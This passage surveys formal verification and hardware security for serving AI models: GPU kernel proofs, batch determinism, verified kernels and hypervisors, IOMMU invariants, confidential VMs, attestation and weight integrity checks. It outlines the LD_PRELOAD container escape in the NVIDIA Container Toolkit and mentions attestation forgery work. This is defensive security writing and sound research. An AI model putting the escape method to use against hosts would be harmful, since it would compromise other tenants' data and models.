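The second form avoids very large intermediate values, and multiplying its numerator and denominator by e^M gives the first. Volta clears the fractions and subtracts one side from the other, which leaves a sum of terms p × e^h, where p and h are polynomials in the inputs and no two exponents are the same. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero, so Volta only has to collect terms and check that each coefficient is zero. The SMT solver Z3 could not solve the same problem for FlashAttention, a widely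 used attention algorithm. When the researchers added the rule e^x × e^y = e^(x+y), Z3 still failed after more than five minutes.

Volta verified optimised matrix multiplications, several versions of FlashAttention and a convolution that a language model had written. Solving the equations took less than three minutes in each case. It also rejected the three faulty programs from NVIDIA's tutorial.

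The method requires fixed array sizes and does not allow branches or memory addresses to depend on the data. This excludes the code that picks experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The evaluation also compares only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way. Such a check would probably miss the overflow in CVE-2026-73558, which occurs far into the array.

Volta also treats all values as real numbers, so both lines of the rounding example equal 1. Its proofs therefore can't show that a result is independent of the batch. The choice is deliberate, because requiring a bit-for-bit match with the reference would reject nearly all optimised code.

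Later systems extend this approach. LARK uses Lean to prove that GPU kernels match their PyTorch descriptions, again over exact real numbers. Zhang and colleagues applied it to ten kernels taken at random from open-source serving frameworks, verifying nine and finding a previously unknown data race in the tenth. LARK models memory as unbounded, so its proofs don't exclude out-of-bounds access. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and Martínez, 2026) has an agent rewrite a complicated kernel into a simpler one, then proves the simpler one equivalent to a reference. Only tests check that the simpler version matches the original, which weakens the guarantee. But the method handles "mega-kernels", which are hard to validate, and it found four previously unreported issues in them, including two clear bugs.

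In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) reason about 32-bit numbers and find errors that proofs over real numbers miss. They attempted 30 problems from a standard benchmark. Their proofs assume that the reference and the GPU kernel compute functions such as exponentials identically, which can be false if the reference runs on a CPU.

These proofs also need a correct specification. ProofWright proved full equivalence for 14 of its 100 GPU kernels, using a language model to translate the specification into annotations, which the researchers then checked by hand. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can be written as (x + |x|) / 2. The paper omits the parentheses in both the annotation and the code, leaving x + |x| / 2. For x = 2, this gives 3 instead of 2. The omission may be only a misprint, but VerCors would accept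 the code because it matches the annotation.

### Comparing two runs of one GPU kernel

Qin and colleagues compare each GPU kernel with itself, so they don't need a reference for Vosti's proof. They write the kernels in Triton, a Python-based language that operates on tiles, which are small rectangular pieces of a matrix.

In matrix multiplication, each row of the input a belongs to one token, b holds the weights, and c is the output. The dimensions are M × K for a, K × N for b and M × N for c. The contract compares run L, which processes a whole batch, with run R, which processes a single token:

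```
for all runs L and R with the same K, N and tile sizes,
where R has only one row, and every row x of L:
    if    row x of a in L  =  row 0 of a in R
    and   b in L           =  b in R
    then  row x of c in L  =  row 0 of c in R,  bit for bit
```

The contract puts no condition on the other rows of a in run L, which may hold any other customer's tokens. The GPU kernel itself works like this:

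```
for every tile (i, j) of c, independently:
    S = 0
    for k = 0, 1, 2, ... in order:
        A = the rows of tile i in a, columns in slice k
        B = the columns of tile j in b, rows in slice k
        S = S + A × B
    store S as tile (i, j) of c
```

The verifier first pairs the operations of the two runs. If tiles are 16 rows high, row 37 of the batch is row 5 of tile 2. The verifier pairs the work on that tile in run L with the work on tile 0 in run R, and pairs the passes through the inner loop in order. Both loops make the same number of passes because K and the slice width are the same in both runs.

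It then traces dependencies backwards from the output. Row 5 of the stored tile depends on row 5 of S after the last pass. That row depends only on row 5 of S before the pass, row 5 of A and all of B. Repeating this leads back to the initial zeros in S, row 37 of a, and the weights.

Z3 checks the conditions this argument relies on, including that the paired tiles contain the selected rows, that the loops have equal ranges, and that the contract's "if" lines cover every input the trace reached. The rest of the proof is by induction. S starts at zero in both runs, and each pass applies the same operation to equal values, so the selected rows stay equal to the end. The proof uses no laws of arithmetic. Rounding can't make the runs differ, because both round the same numbers in the same order.

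If the code split the sum into two parts for small batches and four for large ones, the loops would no longer correspond, and the verifier would reject the GPU kernel. Vosti therefore chooses tile sizes based on the dimensions of the weights, never the number of tokens. If it has no verified configuration for an operation, it does not run that operation, whereas many engines would try several configurations and keep the fastest.

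### Masked tiles in attention

Attention is harder to verify because prefill and decode can run loops of different lengths for the same token. A mask hides all positions after the token's own. Suppose the GPU kernel reads keys in tiles of 32 and handles 64 query tokens together. The token at position 70 needs positions 0 to 70, which lie in the first three tiles. During decode, the loop stops after the third tile. During prefill, the same group of queries includes position 127, so the loop also reads a fourth tile, all of which is masked for position 70.

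The third tile is partly masked. The GPU kernel sets the weights for positions 71 to 95 to zero, and the verifier tracks these zeros through the code to determine that the values at those positions don't affect the result. Those values therefore don't have to be equal in the two runs.

The verifier proves that the extra pass for the fourth tile changes nothing, so it can skip this pass when it pairs the loops. The GPU kernel keeps a running maximum, a running total and a weighted sum for each query. If a tile is fully masked for a query, the code explicitly retains the old values of all three. In vLLM's batch-invariant attention code in Triton, however, a fully masked tile can change the running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which is harmless over the real numbers but changes later rounding.

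The argument about zeros depends on Vosti's unchecked assumption that the masked values are finite. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity gives "not a number", and any sum that includes it is also "not a number". An infinite value at position 90 could therefore corrupt the result for position 70 during prefill but not during decode.

### Tests against vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang have optional modes meant to remove this variation. Qin and colleagues compared them with Vosti on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They ran prompts alone and in batches, split prompts into chunks of different sizes, compared prefill with decode, and compared reused cache entries with fresh computation. For each model, they made 784 comparisons to check whether two complete sets of logits were identical. The table gives the number that matched.

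| Engine and mode | Attention code | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

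Both special modes appear to work when tested only on Llama with FlashAttention 3. Gemma restricts some of its layers to a window of recent tokens, and FlashAttention 3 uses a length bound for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to apply that window. The result also affects the tiling, so one customer's long prompt can change the rounding in another customer's request. SGLang's Triton code uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, and on Llama only 3 of 384 comparisons between the two matched. These mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the modes were not designed to meet Vosti's broader definition of determinism.

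Vosti also passed every comparison on five other Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion weights, for a total of 5,488 matches across seven models. These tests complement Vosti's proof because they exercise the compiler and the GPU, which the proof assumes to be correct.

During decode, Vosti produced between 1.36 and 3.19 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. Its prefill was slower than both vLLM's and SGLang's. Vosti uses small tiles, which suit decode, while vLLM's larger ones suit long prompts. In a simulated series of coding-agent sessions, where decode took over 90 percent of the time, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes. For such work, an operator who already uses vLLM's batch-invariant modes could get a proof and more speed by switching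 to Vosti, but most operators run the default modes and would lose speed.

### Fixing the choice of GPU kernel

Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, removes most of that loss in a different way. They observe that many fast GPU kernels already process each request the same way in any batch. The variation arises because the engine chooses among these kernels and sets their parameters according to the current batch.

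Detent represents these choices as a small program and builds a graph of how its values depend on each other. It then finds the smallest set of values that, once fixed, blocks every path from the batch to a choice. For FlashAttention 3 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the graph has 8,076 values, and fixing three is enough. One of the three is the number of parts the code splits a sum into. A tuner picks the fixed values for the expected workload before the server starts.

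On four H100 GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the default engines, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Unlike Vosti's tests, these included a mixture-of-experts model.

Detent's guarantee is narrower, however. It controls which GPU kernel runs, but the user must supply kernels that are independent of the batch, and nothing proves that they are. Contracts like Vosti's could fill this gap. Xin and colleagues also assume that, apart from rounding, each output depends only on its own request. An engine that reads a stale cache block breaks that assumption, so Detent does not replace a proof of the cache invariant. If a batch falls outside the conditions under which the fixed values are valid, the engine stops with an error, which protects determinism but could cause an outage.

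### What the proofs still trust

Vosti's proof is about Triton source code, so it relies on the Triton compiler to preserve the order of operations. It also relies on the verifier's translation of that code and its rules for tile operations, such as the rule that a row of a matrix product depends on only one row of the first matrix. Volta and LARK can check PTX, which removes the compilers that produce it from the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's software still has to turn PTX into machine code, and the GPU has to execute it correctly. A proof that the source is race-free would not help if the software or the GPU reordered memory accesses in a way the memory model forbids.

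Vendor libraries are another large gap. KernelArmor checks that a program calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, with large enough buffers and the right permissions, but it assumes the library works. In its experiment with the coding agent, every final program for the two tasks built around matrix multiplication called cuBLAS, so the proof did not cover the multiplication. Vosti avoids the problem by using its own Triton code for matrix multiplication, which makes prefill somewhat slower.

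None of these proofs shows that a model split over several GPUs computes the same function as it does on one. KernelArmor analyses one GPU kernel launch at a time. In a set of 23 known races, it found all 14 that occurred within a single launch. The other nine were outside its scope because they involved the CPU, a second GPU or another operation running at the same time. Detent adds the results from different GPUs in a fixed order, and tests support its claim of batch invariance across GPUs. An operator of a model too large for one GPU can therefore have proofs about individual kernels but must rely on testing for the communication between GPUs.

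## Operating systems, hypervisors and GPU access

Production engines are far larger than the small engine Qin and colleagues verified, but AI tools can search code of that size for bugs. In Ding, Wang and Chen's *FM-AGENT* (2026), language models found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines, about the size of vLLM. Coding agents had written these systems, and developers had already tested them. The tool infers what each function should do from how other functions use it, then reasons through the code in ordinary language. This reasoning is not always right. In a preliminary experiment, the model correctly predicted the results of 438 out of 444 runs of small functions. The tool also handles only sequential functions, whereas much of a serving engine is concurrent. It can therefore improve an engine, but it does not show that an attacker cannot take it over.

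Containment avoids the need to verify the serving engine. The operator assumes that an attacker may eventually control the engine, and verifies the much smaller layer of software that confines it. This layer can be an operating system kernel, which separates processes, or a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one host.

### What an isolation theorem promises

Call the process or virtual machine that holds the engine a compartment. A full isolation theorem has roughly this form:

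```
for every program E running in compartment c, and every step E takes:
    integrity:        memory that c may not write stays unchanged
    confidentiality:  what E observes does not depend on
                      memory that c may not read
```

The theorem holds for every program E, so its proof doesn't depend on the engine's code. It still holds if an attacker replaces every instruction in the engine, because the result is another program E. The kernel or hypervisor may still change other memory when the engine makes a permitted request, such as sending a message, and a real theorem has to include these exceptions.

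The attacker still has access to everything inside the compartment, which for an inference engine includes the decrypted weights, the prompts of all current users, the KV cache, and any open network connections and passwords. The attacker can read all of it and can send false replies or none. The theorem protects what the operator has put elsewhere, such as the web server's encryption keys, the logs and other customers' virtual machines. Security therefore depends as much on how the operator divides the service into compartments as on the proof.

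### The three seL4 theorems

seL4's developers proved functional correctness first, in 2009. Every behaviour of the kernel's C code is one that an abstract specification allows. This does not give isolation by itself, because the specification lets a system designer give two compartments access to the same page of memory, and a correct kernel will do so.

The 2011 integrity theorem for seL4 states that a program, acting directly or through the kernel, can change only the objects that a policy lets it change. To use an object, such as a page of memory, a program must hold a capability for it, which is a record in the kernel that grants a particular right. The capabilities that programs hold at the start determine the policy on which objects each program may change.

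The information-flow theorem followed in 2013. It establishes a form of noninterference between partitions, under stricter conditions. The kernel must run the partitions on a fixed schedule, because if one partition could give up its unused time, the next could learn something from its own start time. Partitions must also poll their devices instead of receiving interrupts. These conditions suit an aircraft better than a busy model server, where leaving expensive hardware idle costs a lot of money.

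To extend these results to the compiled kernel, the developers check the output of GCC, an ordinary compiler. They don't use CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, because it produces slower code and its proof uses a different logic and a different formal account of C (Colias Group, 2025).

seL4 can also serve as the base of a hypervisor. *x86-64 VMM for seL4*, by the company Neutrality and the Trustworthy Systems group in Sydney, proposes this because the common hypervisors Xen and KVM require users to trust hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In such a design, each virtual machine gets its own support program to imitate hardware, and seL4 confines that program too. A guest that exploits a bug in its support program gains control of a program that served only that guest. However, the original seL4 proofs cover a single processor core, and a GPU server has dozens.

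### Proving safety for arbitrary code

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel for teaching, but it runs on several cores and has a file system, which makes it harder to verify in some ways than seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved in Rocq that it maintains its invariants at every instruction on a model of an eight-core RISC-V computer. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base. The model includes page tables, interrupts, devices that write to memory and power failures.

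One part of the proof shows how a theorem can cover every possible program. It begins with an invariant for a core running a user's program. The core is in unprivileged mode, and its registers and the address of its next instruction may have any value. The page table, which translates the program's addresses into physical ones, gives the program access only to its own memory. Any interruption leads to the kernel's handler.

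The proof then covers a single cycle, in which the core fetches an instruction that may be any pattern of bits. After every possible instruction, either the invariant still holds or the core has entered the kernel at the handler's address. By induction, the program can never write to kernel memory or enter the kernel at any other address. The first version of the invariant also required the core to be awake, but RISC-V has an instruction that lets an unprivileged program put the core to sleep. The invariant had to allow this, which is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core.

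Working at the hardware level exposed an isolation bug that a proof about C code could easily miss. RISC-V processors may keep old instructions in a cache after the memory they came from has changed. xv6 did not clear this cache before starting a new program, so a process could execute instructions left over from an earlier process that used the same page.

The researchers also found a bug in the official RISC-V model that their proof relies on. When one core removed a page from a page table, another core could restore it while updating a status bit. They noticed this because they could not prove their page-table invariant. To look for other errors in the model, they compared its behaviour with that of an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor.

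The xv6 theorem does not include noninterference. For example, a failed memory request reveals to a process that other processes have used up the memory. The theorem does not include progress either, so a kernel that stopped running a process forever would still satisfy it.

xv6 has a sandbox for untrusted programs, and its theorem shows what to expect from a compromised engine. The sandbox blocks six system calls, including those that open files and kill other processes, but the program keeps any files and connections it inherited. Once an untrusted program has started, the theorem still guarantees that the kernel is intact and that files change only through what the program inherited. But it allows any text at all on the console until the machine restarts, because the program could print a convincing imitation of the system's own prompt. Behind a verified kernel, a compromised engine would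 leave the host intact in the same way, while users could not trust any reply until the operator restarted the engine from a clean copy.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

A hypervisor uses a second layer of address translation to control which memory each virtual machine can reach. Each guest operating system has page tables that map its programs' addresses to what it treats as physical memory. The processor then translates the resulting addresses again using "stage-two" tables, which the hypervisor controls and the guest cannot change.

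Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has placed a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine beneath its existing hypervisor (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The hypervisor still creates, schedules and migrates virtual machines, but it now has fewer privileges. For any operation on a virtual machine's memory or registers, it must send a request to the isolation engine, which checks each one. The design follows a 1981 idea called the separation kernel, which enforces boundaries and leaves all other decisions to other software.

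AWS wrote the EC2 isolation engine in a restricted subset of Rust and proved its properties in Isabelle. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives an example of functional correctness. A guest's virtual processor must already be on to send a request to switch itself on, so the specification requires the isolation engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The proofs also show that each verified operation finishes, stays within its memory and never stops with a run-time error.

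The confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference for each step, meaning that if two machine states look the same to an observer before the step, they still look the same afterwards. The integrity proof shows that an operation on one virtual machine does not affect another's private state.

According to Mulligan, the confidentiality result holds "up-to permitted flows" of information out of a guest. Some of these flows are unavoidable, because a guest has to reveal its requests to the hypervisor. Anyone relying on the theorem should read the list of permitted flows, since a long enough list would leave nothing confidential.

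### What the Nitro proof does not cover

The announcements suggest broader coverage than the proofs have so far. InfoQ (June 2026) reported that the isolation engine provides mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines. AWS's own account is narrower, with Saidi writing in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues also include power management, some utility operations and part of memory-fault handling, but they list the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts as future work.

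Servers normally connect to their GPUs over PCI, so the missing part is the one that model serving needs most. The first Graviton5 machines to use the isolation engine are general-purpose servers without GPUs. The isolation proved by the current theorem could protect a web server, a parser or a key store on such a machine, but the theorem does not yet show that a virtual machine with a GPU is confined.

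The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS proved the isolation engine's locks and other concurrency code separately, with different tools. Amazon Science defers its explanation of how the main proof treats concurrent code to a later post. AWS relies on design rather than proof to prevent leaks through shared hardware. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes AWS's policy of limiting which hardware resources customers share. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would let them check the exceptions and assumptions.

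### Other verified hypervisors

Mulligan names SeKVM as one of the projects that inspired Amazon's project. SeKVM divides KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, into a small, highly privileged core and a large remainder that cannot read guests' memory. Its proof covers multiprocessor hardware with page tables shared between CPUs, which most earlier proofs left out. Operators can therefore keep Linux and its many device drivers without trusting Linux to isolate guests.

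*ACE* (2025), a system for small RISC-V devices, removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, but its developers have proved only the memory safety of a core part. A memory-safe monitor could still map the same page into two virtual machines, so the proof does not establish isolation. BlueRock, a company that builds on the small NOVA kernel, aims to verify its whole virtualisation stack, including a "bare-metal property" that software in a virtual machine behaves as it would on real hardware. *Modular, Full-System Verification*, by Malecha, Dang and colleagues, presents a related method that divides the machine model by privilege level. This makes it easier to prove "robust safety", meaning properties that hold whatever the untrusted code does.

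Automation is making it more practical to verify software that wasn't designed for it. *Spoq* (Li, Li and colleagues) translates C code, including macros and inline assembly, into a form suitable for proofs in Rocq. A successor, published in 2026, verified security properties of four real system codebases without modifying them. It replaces reasoning about the individual bits of each pointer with simpler abstractions that are much easier for an SMT solver to handle. If this approach works for larger hypervisors, operators might not have to replace their existing ones.

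### How a GPU gets around the page tables

The xv6 argument works because every instruction a program executes goes through the page table. A GPU reads and writes the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which doesn't use the processor's page tables. Engines depend on DMA because copying weights and cache blocks through the processor would be slow.

A compromised engine could trick the GPU's driver into starting a copy to the wrong address. The GPU could then overwrite the kernel, even though the processor executes no forbidden instruction and its page tables are all correct. An isolation theorem that considers only processor instructions would therefore not hold on the real machine, even though it is true of its model.

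xv6 faces the same problem with its disk controller, which also uses DMA. Kaashoek and Zeldovich handle it by including the controller in their trusted model and proving that xv6's driver always follows the controller's protocol. This is feasible for a simple disk with a public specification. NVIDIA's driver for Linux has hundreds of thousands of lines, and much of the work now happens in firmware on the GPU, which NVIDIA distributes only in compiled form. Engineers can't write an accurate model of firmware they can't read.

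### Bringing the device inside the theorem

An IOMMU is hardware that sits between devices and memory and checks each DMA request against a table for the device that sent it. If the table has no entry for the requested address, the request fails. Nearly all modern servers have one.

The IOMMU lets engineers treat a GPU in the same way that the xv6 proof treats a user's program. They model the GPU as a device that may try to read or write any address at any moment. They don't have to describe its driver or firmware, because the model already allows the worst that either could do to the host's memory. The proof then needs this invariant:

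```
for every device d assigned to virtual machine v:
    every page in d's IOMMU table belongs to v
```

It also needs an invariant that only the verified layer can change the IOMMU tables. Together with a model of the IOMMU, these imply that the GPU cannot read or write anyone else's memory on the host.

The verified layer must preserve the invariant whenever memory changes hands. Suppose that virtual machine A has a GPU and gives up page 500, which the hypervisor wants to give to B. The steps must happen in this order:

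```
1. remove page 500 from A's stage-two table and A's GPU's IOMMU table
2. clear cached copies of the old entries; wait for pending accesses
3. fill the page with zeros
4. add the page to B's table
```

If a programmer forgets the IOMMU table in step 1, A's GPU can read B's data even though A's processor cannot. Without step 2, A's GPU can still do so briefly, because an IOMMU caches recently used entries. Without step 3, B receives any data A left behind. A verifier would reject each of these mistakes if the model includes the caches and the specification includes confidentiality.

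A device can avoid the IOMMU's check by using address translation services, a feature that lets it keep its own copies of table entries and mark its requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally lets these requests through, so the operator has to switch the feature off or add the GPU to the trusted computing base. GPUs that run a large model together often exchange data over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which bypass the host's IOMMU. It is safest to assume that all GPUs on the same links belong to one compartment.

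### Tenants who share one GPU

An IOMMU protects the host's memory but not the GPU's, which holds the weights, the KV cache and users' prompts. When two tenants share a GPU, its page tables keep their memory separate, and the driver and firmware manage those tables. A proof of separation on the GPU therefore has to cover the driver and firmware or assume they are correct, although the IOMMU lets engineers leave them out of proofs about host memory.

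Recent data-centre GPUs can be split into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and part of the cache. This reduces what tenants share, but NVIDIA has not published a proof that the partitions are isolated. Giving a GPU to one tenant at a time is easier to reason about, but the host then has to clear the GPU's memory between tenants and make sure the last one has not altered the firmware.

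NVIDIA uses formal verification in its firmware. In a case study published by AdaCore, which sells the tools, NVIDIA's security staff describe starting a trial of SPARK in 2018 and later using it in security-critical firmware. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, and its tools can prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or out-of-bounds accesses. With more work, engineers can also prove that the program meets a specification. Proving the absence of run-time errors rules out a large class of bugs in the code it covers, but the firmware could still map one tenant's memory into another's page table. Since the firmware is closed, customers cannot check which parts NVIDIA has proved or what the proofs assume.

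When many users share one engine, their requests run in the same process, so neither the GPU's page tables nor the hypervisor distinguishes between them. Separating them requires either a proof about the engine, such as Vosti's, or a monitor inside the compartment, such as GIFT's, which tracks who owns each region of GPU memory.

### A container escape as a test case

Many GPU clouds separate customers with containers. A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes that see only some of the machine's files, network connections and other processes. All the containers on a machine share one Linux kernel, so the boundary between them is weaker than the boundary between virtual machines.

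In July 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU. When a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs on the host with full administrator rights. In versions up to 1.17.7, one of these helpers inherited environment variables from the container's image and started in the container's file system.

One of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before the program starts. The attacker prepares an image that contains a malicious library and sets LD_PRELOAD to its location. When the cloud provider starts the container, the helper loads the library, and the attacker's code runs as administrator on the host. The build file in Wiz's example was only three lines long. On a shared machine, the attacker could then read or alter other customers' data and models.

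The flaw violated the authorisation invariant that no privileged program on the host runs code from a customer's image. A proof of that invariant for the toolkit would have excluded the flaw, but only if the specification treated environment variables as input from the attacker. A verified Linux kernel would not have prevented it, because Linux behaved correctly when it loaded the library named in a privileged program's settings. Memory safety would not have helped either, because the flaw was not a memory error.

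Running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine would have limited the damage, even without any proof about the toolkit. The attacker would then have taken over only the Linux system inside that virtual machine, not the physical host. A hypervisor's isolation theorem covers this case because it applies to every program a guest might run, including a malicious kernel. The attacker would have obtained only the data and models in that virtual machine, most of which were the attacker's own.

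However, an administrator inside that virtual machine also controls the GPU driver and can make the GPU read or write any address. The hypervisor's theorem therefore has to include the IOMMU invariant. Without it, the proof would not rule out the attacker reaching the real host through the GPU.

### Comparing the designs

The simplest design puts a shared engine in one virtual machine with its own GPUs. Customers' requests can still share batches and cached prefixes, which keeps the economic advantages of serving many customers together. This design protects the rest of the data centre from the engine but does not protect customers from one another, because an API client who takes over the engine can read every prompt it is processing.

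If each tenant has a separate engine, virtual machine and GPU, the hypervisor's theorem also covers the boundary between tenants. With a noninterference theorem that includes devices, no bug in one tenant's scheduler, cache or GPU kernels could reveal another tenant's prompts through memory. The arrangement is expensive because each tenant needs its own copy of the weights and each engine can batch only one tenant's requests. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 20 tenants would need 2.8 terabytes of GPU memory for the weights alone. The arrangement makes sense for a bank or hospital that keeps its GPUs busy, but not for someone who asks a few questions a day.

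A small verified monitor beside Linux can enforce either arrangement on ordinary servers. Linux keeps its drivers and scheduler, while the monitor controls the stage-two and IOMMU page tables. An attacker who takes over Linux can stop the service, since Linux still decides what runs, but cannot read the memory of a protected virtual machine. SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine both use versions of this split. Confidential virtual machines serve a similar purpose using encryption in the processor.

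| Design | What an attacker gets by taking over one engine | What the proof must cover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared engine in a virtual machine | The weights and the data of every user of that engine | The hypervisor's isolation layer and the IOMMU tables | No separation between users |
| One engine, virtual machine and GPU per tenant | The weights and one tenant's data | The same, with noninterference between virtual machines | A copy of the weights for each tenant, and smaller batches |
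| Verified monitor beside Linux, enforcing either arrangement | The same as in the arrangement it enforces | The monitor, which replaces Linux in the trusted computing base for isolation | Linux can still stop the service |

For most operators, a shared engine behind a verified monitor is the most realistic choice, with separate GPUs for customers whose data justifies the expense. None of these designs protects the weights from an attacker who controls the engine, because the engine uses them to answer requests. Separate engines also create more copies of the weights to target. Protecting the weights therefore depends on controlling what can leave the compartment over the network.

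## Encryption, boot and remote attestation

A proof applies to one particular program, and a remote customer cannot see which program a provider is running. An operator could publish a verified engine with its proofs, then run a modified copy that logs every prompt, and the replies would look the same. Remote attestation addresses this with a hardware-signed report of which software a machine has loaded. A key server can use the same report to check whether a machine may decrypt the model weights, so attestation protects the model's owner as well as the customer.

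### Measuring the boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system kernel, which starts the inference engine. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and mixes the hash into a register, often in a small security chip called a TPM. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value. With H for a cryptographic hash function:

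```
m0 = 0
m1 = H(m0, H(boot loader))
m2 = H(m1, H(kernel))
m3 = H(m2, H(engine and its settings))
```

If an attacker replaces the kernel, the boot loader hashes the new kernel before running it, so m2 already differs from its expected value when the malicious code gets control. That code can add any value to the register, but it would have to find a hash collision to reach the expected m3. No earlier stage checks the firmware that takes the first measurement, so that firmware belongs to the trusted computing base.

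A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor encrypts against the host. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP and Intel calls its version TDX. The processor's security firmware or a similar trusted component measures what the machine starts with and, on request, signs a report that looks roughly like this:

```
report = sign(hardware key,
              measurement, firmware version, debug setting, guest data)
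```

The software inside the machine fills in the guest data, typically with a public key and a random number that the verifier has just sent. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurement is on its list of approved software, that debugging is off and that the random number matches the one it sent. Without the random number, an attacker could replay an old report. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which describes a protocol for attesting client applications, lists replay, tampering, forgery and relaying as the attacks to rule out.

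The signature on an attestation report is useful only if an attacker cannot obtain one for a forged report. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes forging reports on AMD's platform with software alone. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged them on Intel's platform with a small board attached to the server's memory.

### Bringing the GPU inside

The processor's encryption doesn't extend to the GPU's memory, where the weights and prompts have to go. One of the two solutions Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe uses GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, that can isolate their own memory, switch off debugging features and sign a report about themselves. The confidential virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, so the host can read only ciphertext on the link between them.

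The other solution attaches an ordinary GPU to the isolated machine and relies on the processor or hypervisor to stop everything else from accessing the GPU. Data crosses the link between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a research design for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. Most of the inference server is untrusted and handles only ciphertext. A small loader, in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the data, sends it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader accepts accelerator programs only if a build server has signed them, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. Everything outside the loader can change often without affecting confidentiality. The loader is also a far more realistic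 target for a proof than a whole inference engine, because it does only a few simple jobs.

Cohere, a language model developer, sells a service built on the first approach. Its *Security Model* describes a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU, dedicated to one customer.

| | Anthropic's research design | Cohere's service |
|---|---|---|
| Where software first decrypts the prompt | An API server, which encrypts it again for the loader | Inside the confidential virtual machine |
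| What the hardware attests | The loader's boot, through a TPM | The virtual machine and the GPU |
| Link to the GPU | Depends on the accelerator | Encrypted |
| Must the customer trust the hypervisor? | Yes | No |

Anthropic's design relies on a trusted hypervisor, so an isolation theorem for that hypervisor would directly strengthen the design. Cohere's design removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base but adds processor and GPU firmware, some of it closed source. Attestation reports identify the firmware version and show that it is genuine, but customers can't inspect the firmware itself. Cohere also lists side channels, deep physical attacks and traffic patterns as remaining risks, and the host can still stop the service.

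### Releasing the decryption key

The weights sit encrypted in ordinary storage until a server needs them. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server obtains the key as follows:

1. The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and puts the public key in its attestation report.
2. It sends the report to a key server, through a host that it doesn't trust.
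3. The key server checks the report and encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key.
4. The program decrypts the result with its private key, which has never left the protected memory.

The host can block these messages but cannot read the key to the weights. If it substitutes its own public key in step 2, the hardware's signature no longer matches.

The key server's policy protects the weights, and changing the policy may be much easier than breaking the encryption. If the key server belongs to the cloud provider, someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can add a rule that gives them the key. The owner can avoid this risk by running the key server on their own machine, but then has to build and secure it. RAND's two highest security levels for weights require the key to stay inside a protected environment, so the key server has to run in one too.

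An attacker can also start an old version of the protected program that has a known flaw. The report will be genuine, so the key server will release the key to a program the attacker knows how to take over, unless the owner has removed that version from the approved list.

### Checking the weights block by block

The boot measurement doesn't cover the weights, because the engine reads them from disk after the machine has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models in confidential virtual machines, includes a short fingerprint of the weights in the measurement, along with kernel code that checks every later read against it. The fingerprint is the root of a hash tree. For a file of four blocks, B1 to B4, the tree looks like this:

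```
                   root = H(h12, h34)
                  /                  \
         h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
          /         \             /         \
    h1 = H(B1)  h2 = H(B2)   h3 = H(B3)  h4 = H(B4)
```

When the engine asks for block 3, the kernel reads B3 from the disk, along with h4 and h12. It doesn't trust any of them. It then computes:

```
x3   = H(B3 as read)
x34  = H(x3, h4 as read)
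x    = H(h12 as read, x34)
return B3 only if x = root
```

A host that changes one weight in B3 can also change h4 and h12, since they are on the same disk. But if x equals the root, the inputs to the last hash must have been the original h12 and h34, unless the host has found a collision. So x34 equals h34. By the same argument, x3 equals h3 and the block is the original B3. This reasoning works for a tree of any depth, and all it assumes about the hash function is that nobody can find a collision.

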